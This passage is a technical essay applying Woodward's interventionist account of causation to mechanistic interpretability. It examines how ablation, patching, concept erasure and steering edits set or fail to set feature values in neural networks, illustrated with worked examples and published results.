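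Observing the population does not settle it either. In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Most people with a medium total therefore have low HDL and high LDL, and about 61% of all people with a medium total have heart disease. A drug that brings people to a medium total through high HDL and low LDL would leave only 10% of them with the disease.

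A randomized trial makes the problem harder to notice. It would produce one number, correct for the drug tested, and the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines consider such an answer misleading without a warning. They prefer to report the whole range, 0.1 to 0.8, or to answer "can't tell".

They then change the figures so that the probability of heart disease depends only on the total: 0.1 if it is low, 0.3 if it is medium and 0.8 if it is high. There are still two ways to reach a medium total, but both now give 0.3, so setting the total has a determinate effect on heart disease. The same manipulation can be ambiguous for a different outcome. Setting the total has no determinate effect on a second disease, because that disease depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is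 high.

Woodward builds this into his account of higher-level causes in *Downward Causation and Levels*. If X has many realizers, it counts as a cause of Y only if all or almost all realizers of a given value of X have the same effect on Y. His standard example is the temperature of a gas. A complete description of the molecules needs more than 10²⁴ numbers, but a vast range of arrangements have the same temperature, and almost all of them affect the pressure in the same way. Someone who wants to explain the pressure can therefore use the temperature and ignore the other details of the molecules. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* proposes a related criterion for a well-defined intervention: the effect under study must be well defined, and the intervention must be a suitable way to find out what that effect is.

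The feature p = a + b fails Woodward's requirement for the outcome Y = 3a − b. The neurons can realize p = 2 in many ways:

| a | b | p | Y = 3a − b | Y = 3a + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6 |

If the outcome were 3a + 3b instead, every choice of a and b that makes p = 2 would give 6, so "set p to 2" would have a definite effect.

A researcher who only reads p off the activations cannot tell these situations apart, because the reading is accurate in both. Steering can be just as misleading. Adding (1, 0) to the two activations raises p by 1, and so does adding (0, 1), but with Y = 3a − b, the first edit raises Y by 3 and the second lowers it by 1. Two teams could each find a vector that reliably increases the feature, test it carefully, and publish opposite conclusions about what the feature does.

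A researcher can remove the ambiguity by showing that all the realizers have the same effect, or by specifying what else has to stay fixed. In the two-feature example, the fixed quantity was t. For p, we could hold the difference a − b fixed. Raising p by 1 then means raising a and b by 0.5 each, and Y rises by 1. This edit is unambiguous, but we need a reason for holding the difference fixed rather than a or b.

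### Causal abstraction as a test of realizers

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements some simpler algorithm. It turns Woodward's demand on realizers into an experiment. The researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model with a few variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which the input consists of four items and the network has to decide whether

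$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result in a variable v, and then compares v with the result for the right pair.

The researcher also needs an alignment map, which converts the activations in a layer into an equally long list of new coordinates and can convert them back without loss. Some of these coordinates form a block that is supposed to encode v. An interchange intervention then goes as follows:

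1. Choose a base input and a source input. Say that in the base the left pair differs and the right pair matches, so the correct answer is "false". In the source, the left pair matches.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give v the value it has on the source. Now v is "true" and the right pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is "true".
3. Run the network on both inputs and apply the map to the activations. In the base run, replace the block for v with the block from the source run and leave the other coordinates alone.
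4. Convert back to activations, let the network finish, and check whether it also answers "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Many different source inputs have a matching left pair, and each can put different numbers into the block, all of which are supposed to realize the value "true". If some of them make the network answer "true" and others do not, the accuracy falls. Total cholesterol would fail this test in the original example and pass it with the revised figures. The base inputs vary too, which tests whether the effect of v depends on the other coordinates in ways the algorithm does not predict. Because the map covers the whole layer, it specifies what stays fixed, so each swap is a definite edit.

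The test usually covers only realizers that arise from actual inputs, not every pattern of numbers that someone could write into the layer. High accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore does not show what will happen after a strong steering edit that creates activations no input would produce. Woodward would allow this restriction, since he accepts a weaker version of his requirement that covers only the values most likely to occur, though he acknowledges that the weaker version leaves some ambiguity. The test result also applies only to the outcome tested. Two realizers may lead to the same top answer even though the network gives that answer a different probability in each case.

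### When every algorithm passes

The alignment map determines which activations count as realizers of v. Distributed alignment search, the method that Sutter and colleagues examine, trains the map to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. This risks circularity, since the training can group activations together as realizers of "true" only because they produce answers that match the algorithm's.

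Sutter and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the map, this can always succeed. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
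- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map that makes it fit the network perfectly on all swaps between inputs. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover from them whatever the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of coordinates into activations that produce the required answer, because such activations always exist. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, since the map requires complete information about the network and its activations.

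The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on the matching task, using a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, accuracy for the algorithm described above dropped substantially in the third layer. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Researchers who tried only linear maps might therefore have taken the drop as a discovery about where the network stores v. The most flexible maps reached more than 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. One other algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the non-linear maps they used.

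They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave perfect accuracy for randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly from the beginning.

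These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights does not use the order of the names to choose the right person, so the near-perfect scores must come largely from what the map has learned. IV* permits each swap because it exempts realizers, and the swap changes v only by changing activations that count as v's realizers under the map. The exemption is justified only to the extent that there are good grounds for calling those activations realizers.

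Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But this restriction assumes that networks encode features linearly, and there is strong evidence that some features are not encoded that way. If we drop the restriction, we have no principled way to decide when a map is too complex. Even the accuracy of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

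The restriction is a good answer for a feature that researchers already have reason to think is linear. It rules out arbitrary groupings of activations and makes the feature definable as a weighted sum, the case where even Baumgartner accepts the exemption for realizers. But it does not by itself ensure that a swap leaves other features unchanged, because a rotation holds fixed whatever is perpendicular to the chosen directions, and other features may not be perpendicular to them.

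Testing the map on new material is a further safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The map had learned something about the particular names rather than a general way in which the network encodes their order. Another check is to fit a map of the same complexity to a random, untrained network. If it scores as well there, the score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the feature.

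Woodward describes a similar gap in *Downward Causation and Levels*. He doubts that his conditions on higher-level causes are sufficient, because a variable might satisfy them and still be a scattered collection of lower-level states that nobody could measure or manipulate as a unit. He would like to require a kind of coherence, like that of a gas when a heat bath acts on all its molecules together, but he says he does not know how to state this precisely. Linearity is one precise way to state it for networks, but it excludes any feature that a network encodes in a curved or more complicated form.

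## First clause: does the edit set the intended value?

When the target variable X is a whole activation vector, almost any edit satisfies I1, the requirement that the edit cause a change in X. But researchers usually describe their edits differently, saying that they removed a head, erased the information about gender, or moved the model halfway from Monday to Thursday. Each description specifies a variable and a value, but the edit may give that variable a different value or leave it unchanged.

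### What value does an ablation write?

As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something in its place. Let h(x) be the component's output on a prompt x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give formulas for three common choices and propose a fourth, optimal ablation:

| Ablation | Value that replaces h(x) | "What if" question |
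|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean | The average of h over a set of prompts | What if it gave its average output on every prompt? |
| Resample | h(x′), where x′ is another prompt picked at random | What if it responded to some other prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | What if it gave the least harmful constant output? |

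The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x;\,h := a),\ M(x))\big],$$

where M(x) is the model's ordinary prediction, M(x; h := a) is its prediction after the edit, and L measures how far apart they are. No general formula gives a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

If X is the component's output, all four ablations satisfy I1. But they set X to different values, so they measure different effects, and the phrase "without the component" does not specify which value.

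*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average over some reference prompts and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose every reference prompt calls for a person's name. A head that always signals "a name comes next" will still do so after mean ablation, but not after zero ablation.

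The two methods can therefore rank components in opposite orders. Suppose that Y = a + b, where a and b are the outputs of heads A and B. On half the prompts a is 9 and on the other half it is 11, so its mean is 10. On half the prompts b is −3 and on the other half it is 3, so its mean is 0. If we measure a head's importance by the average size of the change in Y when we ablate it, we get:

| Ablation | Importance of head A | Importance of head B |
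|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 3 |
| Mean | 1 | 3 |

Zero ablation makes head A look more than three times as important as head B, and mean ablation makes B look three times as important as A. Both results are correct, because A accounts for most of the level of Y and B accounts for most of its variation between prompts. Mean ablation is the better choice for explaining why a model prefers "Paris" on one prompt and "Berlin" on another.

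### Zero need not mean absent

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how to calculate what zero amounts to in a particular case. Their models judge whether statements are true or false, and each true statement has a false partner with nearly the same wording. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, m = 4, favours neither verdict. If h(x) is the ordinary activation and we overwrite it with v, the "dose" is

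$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{h(x) - m}.$$

On the true statement, the neuron's ordinary value of 6 is a dose of +1. The midpoint of 4 is a dose of 0, and the false partner's value of 2 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2. The edit was meant to remove the signal for "true", but it produces a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one from the false statement. Setting the neuron to zero or to its mean is neutral only if that value equals the midpoint. With resampling, the dose depends on the donor, the prompt that supplies the new value. If the donor is another true statement, the neuron may stay close to 6, so the "ablation" removes almost nothing.

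Ahmad and colleagues found that zero and mean ablation of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B gave doses that varied from prompt to prompt. Across four models, 68 of the 81 downstream neurons and directions tested responded roughly linearly to doses between −1 and +1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted responses at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron in different ways should therefore expect different results, even if neither makes a mistake.

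### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information about the prompt that the model needs. It can also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt like a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Suppose that h is 3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half, and that Y = |h|, so Y is always 3. The mean of h is 0, so mean ablation reduces Y from 3 to 0, which makes the component look essential. But setting h to 3 on every prompt leaves Y unchanged. Y therefore does not depend on the information h carries about the prompt, and the drop under mean ablation is entirely due to spoofing.

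Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average than the constant it uses, a*. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage from different constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage beyond what a* causes must therefore come from spoofing.

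However, this method chooses a value for its effect on the output, not its meaning. In the example, Y requires h to be well away from zero, but optimal ablation does not show this. It tests whether the model depends on the information h carries about the prompt, which is narrower than whether it depends on h. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because every possible value of a component may convey some information to the rest of the network.

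### Early evidence that the choice matters

The first systematic comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and relied mainly on GPT-2. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring one component at a time from the original run. One replaces the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent those words, with a spread three times the vectors' normal variation. When they restored groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

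Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in the smallest GPT-2 model, using an indirect object identification task with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. On ordinary prompts, they gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers worked as usual but with the two names' roles reversed. When they used noise instead, the name movers split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides the name movers then recovered the full preference for the right name after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

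I1 suggests a reason to prefer replacing the word over adding noise. Replacement sets the repeated name to "Mary", while noise changes the activations without setting the name to any particular value. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined tests of circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains:

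$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference in the full model}}.$$

The researchers who found the circuit for indirect object identification reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, used means or resampling, and ablated only some token positions or all of them. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation.

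Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on the value an edit sets. One example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program instead of trained, that calculates at each position what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling, which substitutes the activation from another input, therefore leaves the activation unchanged, while zero ablation sets it to zero. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had scored imperfectly on two such models because they used or approximated resampling, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. All three recovered the circuits perfectly once they were adapted to single connections and the answer key was based on resampling.

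Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single attention heads and MLPs in the smallest GPT-2 on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They argue that most of the damage measured with the older methods was spoofing. They also searched for circuits with 1,000 connections. When they replaced the rest of the model with optimal constants, the best circuit's loss (its divergence from the full model's predictions) was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

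Some of this advantage is built in, since the search for a* minimizes the same damage that the comparison measures. Li and Janson also ran a better test, comparing each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

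### What newer work has added

Zero and mean ablation do not always give very different results in newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both to the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks. Their results correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the five models with the highest correlations, the mean activation was within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two methods set the units to almost the same value. GPT-2's means often differed significantly from zero. The choice between zero and mean ablation may therefore matter less in other models than evidence from GPT-2 suggests. But close agreement does not show that zero is neutral, because two nearly identical edits would give similar results whether or not it was.

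*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The difference between these drops is well within the variation between samples.

The choice of ablation method still makes a large difference when researchers ablate most of the network to test a circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that the circuits it tested preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, but in only 3% when it was resampled. The higher figure is partly an artefact, because zeroing also removes components that work against the prediction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for completing Python documentation by patching from corrupted prompts, then tested them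 with mean ablation. The circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The choice of method seems to matter more as more connections are ablated.

Ablating components and ablating connections also still give different results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits that copy part of a sequence, in five Pythia models. Leaving intact every connection that starts from a circuit's components, instead of only the connections that belong to the circuit, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

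### Patches that change nothing

A patch leaves X unchanged if X has the same value in the source and the base. Suppose the source is "The capital of France is" and the base is "The capital of Germany is". Both prompts need a capital to complete them, so a head that encodes the type of fact needed may have the same output on each. If so, patching that head leaves the answer at "Berlin". A researcher might conclude that the head plays no part in the answer, but the experiment never changed what the head encodes. A source such as "The currency of France is" would test whether the head plays a part.

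Patching can still satisfy I1, since a different source could change X. But when X has the same value in both prompts, the patch leaves X unchanged, so a null result does not show whether X affects Y. Such pairs can also distort averages. Suppose a feature has two equally common values and switching between them always changes Y by 6. Half of all randomly chosen sources will have the same value as the base, so the average change in Y will be 3. Researchers can avoid this by measuring X before and after each patch and separating the pairs in which it changed from those in which it did not.

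### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove one property from the activations and leave everything else. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used method, iterative nullspace projection. To erase grammatical number, for example, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to tell singular from plural nouns. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, and compares it with a threshold.
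2. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies along w, so that the probe's weighted sum is always zero:

$$h := h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common answer.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test called amnesic probing, in which researchers then run the rest of the model on the edited vectors. If the predictions change, they conclude that the model was using the property. Otherwise, they conclude that it wasn't.

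The second conclusion depends on the edit having removed the property. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, to remove the difference between stereotypically male and female words. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still told the words apart with 85.0% accuracy. They expected this, because the method only guards against linear classifiers. A transformer's MLPs are non-linear, so they may also be able to use information that a linear classifier cannot find.

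Suppose singular nouns produce the activation pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and plural nouns produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Each activation averages zero for both kinds of noun, so a linear regression gives both activations a weight of zero and there is no direction to remove. But the product of the two activations, which an MLP could easily compute, is 1 for every singular noun and −1 for every plural noun. If the model still chose the right verb forms after the "erasure", we could not infer whether it uses grammatical number.

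Even when a property is linear, setting the probe's weighted sum to zero does not always remove the property. If the network encodes singular as −1 and plural as 1, zero lies halfway between them. If it encodes singular as 0 and plural as 1, the edit makes every noun singular. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with the language model BERT that avoids this ambiguity by aiming each edit at a definite value. The researchers found the directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one, pushed the activations to one side or the other, and compared the verb forms the model predicted.

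Later methods have not fully settled whether erasure works. *LEACE* (2023) calculates a linear erasure without repeated rounds. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also targets non-linear information. But Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that existing non-linear methods leave it uncertain whether the concept is gone or only harder to recover. *MANCE* (2026) notes that researchers can put an edited vector back into the model only if it has the original number of entries.

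Simai and colleagues train an encoder to turn each activation vector into a code that leaves out the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the vector from that code and a given value of the concept. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the code is statistically independent of the concept, then the code contains everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content. Training may not fully achieve perfect rebuilding or make the code fully independent of the concept.

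For I1, the decoder is more useful than the erasure. Given a different value of the concept, the decoder produces a vector of the original size that should encode that value and keep the rest of the content unchanged. This is a learned version of the interventional that Geiger and colleagues propose, which reads the features, replaces one and rebuilds the activation.

### Partway along a straight line

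When a network encodes a feature as a direction, half the steering strength produces half the change. In the two-feature example, adding 0.5e_u raises u by 0.5. But networks encode some concepts along a curve. Suppose the twelve months lie in order around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Adding (−2, 0) moves January to July, but adding half of that moves January to the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month, rather than to April.

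In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. They fitted a smooth curve through these points, which formed a loop. For each pair of days, they moved from one point to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they overwrote the activation and recorded the model's probabilities for every day, averaged over 16 prompts.

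The most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday along the curve, but jumped between non-consecutive days along the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words received more probability than any single answer of the correct type. The same happened with months, letters and ages.

To compare the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those that the model produces without edits. Lower scores mean more natural outputs:

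| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve's success is partly expected, because they drew it through the average activations for the days in between. They also tested the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

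The failure of the straight line matters more for I1 because an edit can set a feature correctly at full strength without setting it to an intermediate value at half strength. A graph of the output against steering strength is therefore not necessarily a graph of the output against the feature, so researchers need to check the feature's value at each strength they use.

I1 does not require the new value to be one that the network could produce on some input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common edits often push activations outside their natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers nonetheless treat the results as evidence about how the model normally works. An unnatural value does not by itself violate any of the four clauses, although Mechanistic Validity's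 *Woodward Interventionism* suggests that it may violate the requirement that an edit reach Y only through X. If a neuron's activation normally stays below 10 and we write in 1,000, we have still set it to 1,000, and whatever then happens through that neuron is a real effect of the change. That effect may tell us little about the effects of ordinary values, for instance because the edit switches on a pathway that the model does not normally use. Woodward does require that an intervention be possible, but this is a much weaker requirement than naturalness, and any number that code can write into memory meets it.

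## Second clause: does the edit cut off the variable's usual causes?

I2 requires that X depend only on the edit once the edit is on. Ablating or patching a component's whole output meets this requirement because the base prompt and the earlier layers no longer affect that output.

Adding a steering vector does not cut off the variable's usual causes. In the two-feature example, where the vector r encodes u and t and Y = 2u + 3t, adding αe_u changes u to u + α, so the variable's value still depends on the prompt.

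Geiger and colleagues note that when two hard interventions target the same variable, the second undoes the first. Setting u to 2 and then to 5 leaves it at 5. Additive edits accumulate instead, so adding 2 and then 5 raises u by 7.

### Hard and soft interventions

The distinction is older than activation editing. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define both kinds with an intervention variable I that has no causes of its own and directly causes only X. While I is off, everything behaves as usual. When I is on, it changes how X gets its value:

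$$\text{hard:}\quad P(X \mid \text{causes of } X) \;\to\; P(X \mid I = \text{on})$$

$$\text{soft:}\quad P(X \mid \text{causes of } X) \;\to\; P(X \mid \text{causes of } X,\ I = \text{on})$$

A hard intervention removes the usual causes of X from the formula for X, while a soft one keeps them but changes how X responds to them. Eberhardt and Scheines call hard interventions "structural" and soft ones "parametric", and treat them as the two ends of a continuum.

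The effect of income on health illustrates the difference between hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention would assign people incomes at random, which would be very expensive and would leave some people without enough to live on. A soft intervention could add $10,000 a year to each person's existing income, which would still depend on education and family background. John Campbell argues that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a belief. A belief that did not depend on someone's other beliefs and experiences might not count as the same person's belief.

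Steering is a soft edit, like the $10,000. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* mentions another, which replaces what a group of units computes with a simpler function of the same inputs. Neither is an intervention on X in Woodward's sense, because I2 allows only hard interventions. Soft edits can still provide good evidence about causes.

### What a soft edit can reveal

Suppose that some property s of the prompt affects both a feature u and the outcome, and that a researcher steers u by α:

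$$u = s + \alpha, \qquad Y = 5s + 2u.$$

The true effect of u on Y is 2 per unit. The researcher cannot see s, and runs the model with and without steering on equal numbers of prompts of each kind:

| s | α | u | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Comparing Y across the values of α gives the right answer. Y averages 3.5 without steering and 5.5 with it, a difference of 2. The best-fitting line through the four points of Y plotted against u has a misleading slope of 4.5, because s raises both u and Y, and the edit does not stop s from raising u.

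The second comparison works because α is exogenous: nothing else in the system influences it. Prompts with s = 1 are as common among the steered runs as among the unsteered runs, so s cannot explain the difference between them. More generally, Eberhardt and Scheines point out that if X had no effect on Y, a soft intervention on X would not be associated with Y, even if a hidden common cause made X and Y correlated. They compare this to economists' instrumental variables. With a language model, the comparison is simpler because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit. The argument also depends on the edit affecting Y only through u, which I3 requires.

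We learn less from a soft edit about what happens at a particular value of X. Suppose that Y is 1 when u exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Adding 2 to u changes Y on a prompt where u is 2, but not on prompts where u is 0 or 4. The average effect over these three prompts is one third, which isn't the effect of setting u to any particular value. Setting u to 4, for example, would give Y = 1 on all of them.

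Adding a constant also can't test directly whether u explains why two prompts get different answers. In the two-feature example, suppose u is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and t is the same on both. Y then differs by 6. Adding 2 to u raises Y by 4 on both prompts, so the difference is still 6. Setting u to the same value on both prompts would remove the difference.

Soft interventions are also less reliable than hard ones when there are hidden common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines give two different causal graphs over three variables, with a hidden common cause for every pair. Soft interventions on all three variables cannot distinguish the two graphs.

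If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that exactly cancel, researchers can work out a causal graph in fewer experiments with soft interventions than with hard ones. A hard intervention on X removes the evidence of what normally causes X, so even researchers who can intervene on several variables at once may need up to log₂N + 1 experiments for a graph of N variables, or four for eight variables. With soft interventions they need only one, though it requires more statistical tests and more data.

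### A direct cause that hard interventions miss

Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* describes a case in which a soft intervention detects a cause that no hard intervention on the observed variables can. The observed variables A, B and C each take the value 0 or 1. A causes B, B causes C, and A also causes C directly. A hidden variable L affects A and C, and a second hidden variable M affects B and C.

A has a direct effect on C only when L and B are both 1. In that case, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that C is 1 from 0.8 to 0.65 if M = 1, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if M = 0. Since M is 1 in 40% of cases, the average change is

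$$0.4 \times (-0.15) + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.$$

Passive observation and hard interventions on A, B and C therefore give exactly the same results as they would if A had no direct effect on C.

One soft intervention on B that works raises the probability that B is 1, given that A and M are both 1, from 0.8 to 0.85, and changes nothing else. Among cases where A and B are both 1, M is now 1 in about 41.5% instead of 40%, so the two effects no longer cancel. C is 1 in about 79.8% of these cases, but would be 1 in exactly 80% if A had no direct effect.

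By Woodward's definition, A is not a direct cause of C relative to the set {A, B, C}, because no hard intervention on A changes C while B stays fixed. Yet a researcher who never observes L or M can show that the direct effect exists. Eberhardt thinks that Woodward could respond in several ways, each with a drawback. Woodward could assume that such exact cancellations do not happen, which is reasonable for most systems but excludes some that his theory should cover. He could maintain that the result is right for {A, B, C} and changes only when L and M join the set. Or he could allow soft interventions. But hard interventions are useful partly because an experimenter can perform them without knowing what normally causes the target, and soft interventions do not always have this advantage. Some soft interventions on B also fail to reveal the effect, such as one that changes only the probability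 that B is 1 when A is 0 and M is 1.

The puzzle is less serious for neural networks, where code can read any activation and hold it fixed. But averaging over prompts can hide an effect, just as averaging over L and M does. If setting a feature to a new value raises Y by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average effect is zero. Measuring the effect on each prompt separately avoids this problem without a soft edit.

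### Adding a vector or clamping a projection

Steering can be made hard along one direction. Let v be a vector of length 1, so that v · h is the component of h along it. The two rules are

$$\text{adding:}\quad h := h + \alpha v, \qquad\qquad \text{clamping:}\quad h := h + (k - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Clamping removes the current component and puts k in its place. If the component is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, clamping to 5 adds 4 to the first and 1 to the second, so X ends up at 5 on both. I2 is about this final value, which no longer depends on the usual causes even though the amount added does. The intervention variable is the target k, not the amount added. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which gives an equivalent formula for language models, attributes the stability of clamping to the term that removes the old component.

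Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, compared the rules on three models that turn text into speech. They made slower and faster copies of 500 recordings without changing the pitch, ran all the versions through each model, and took the direction from the average "slow" activation to the average "fast" one. They then either added a multiple of this direction or clamped the component along it, at one layer, for every piece of speech that the model generated. At a strong "slow" setting, with the same nominal strength for both rules, they found:

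| Model | Edit | Words per second | Word errors | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0% |
| | Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 92% |
| | Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0% |
| | Adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 25% |
| | Clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0% |
| | Adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0% |
| | Clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0% |

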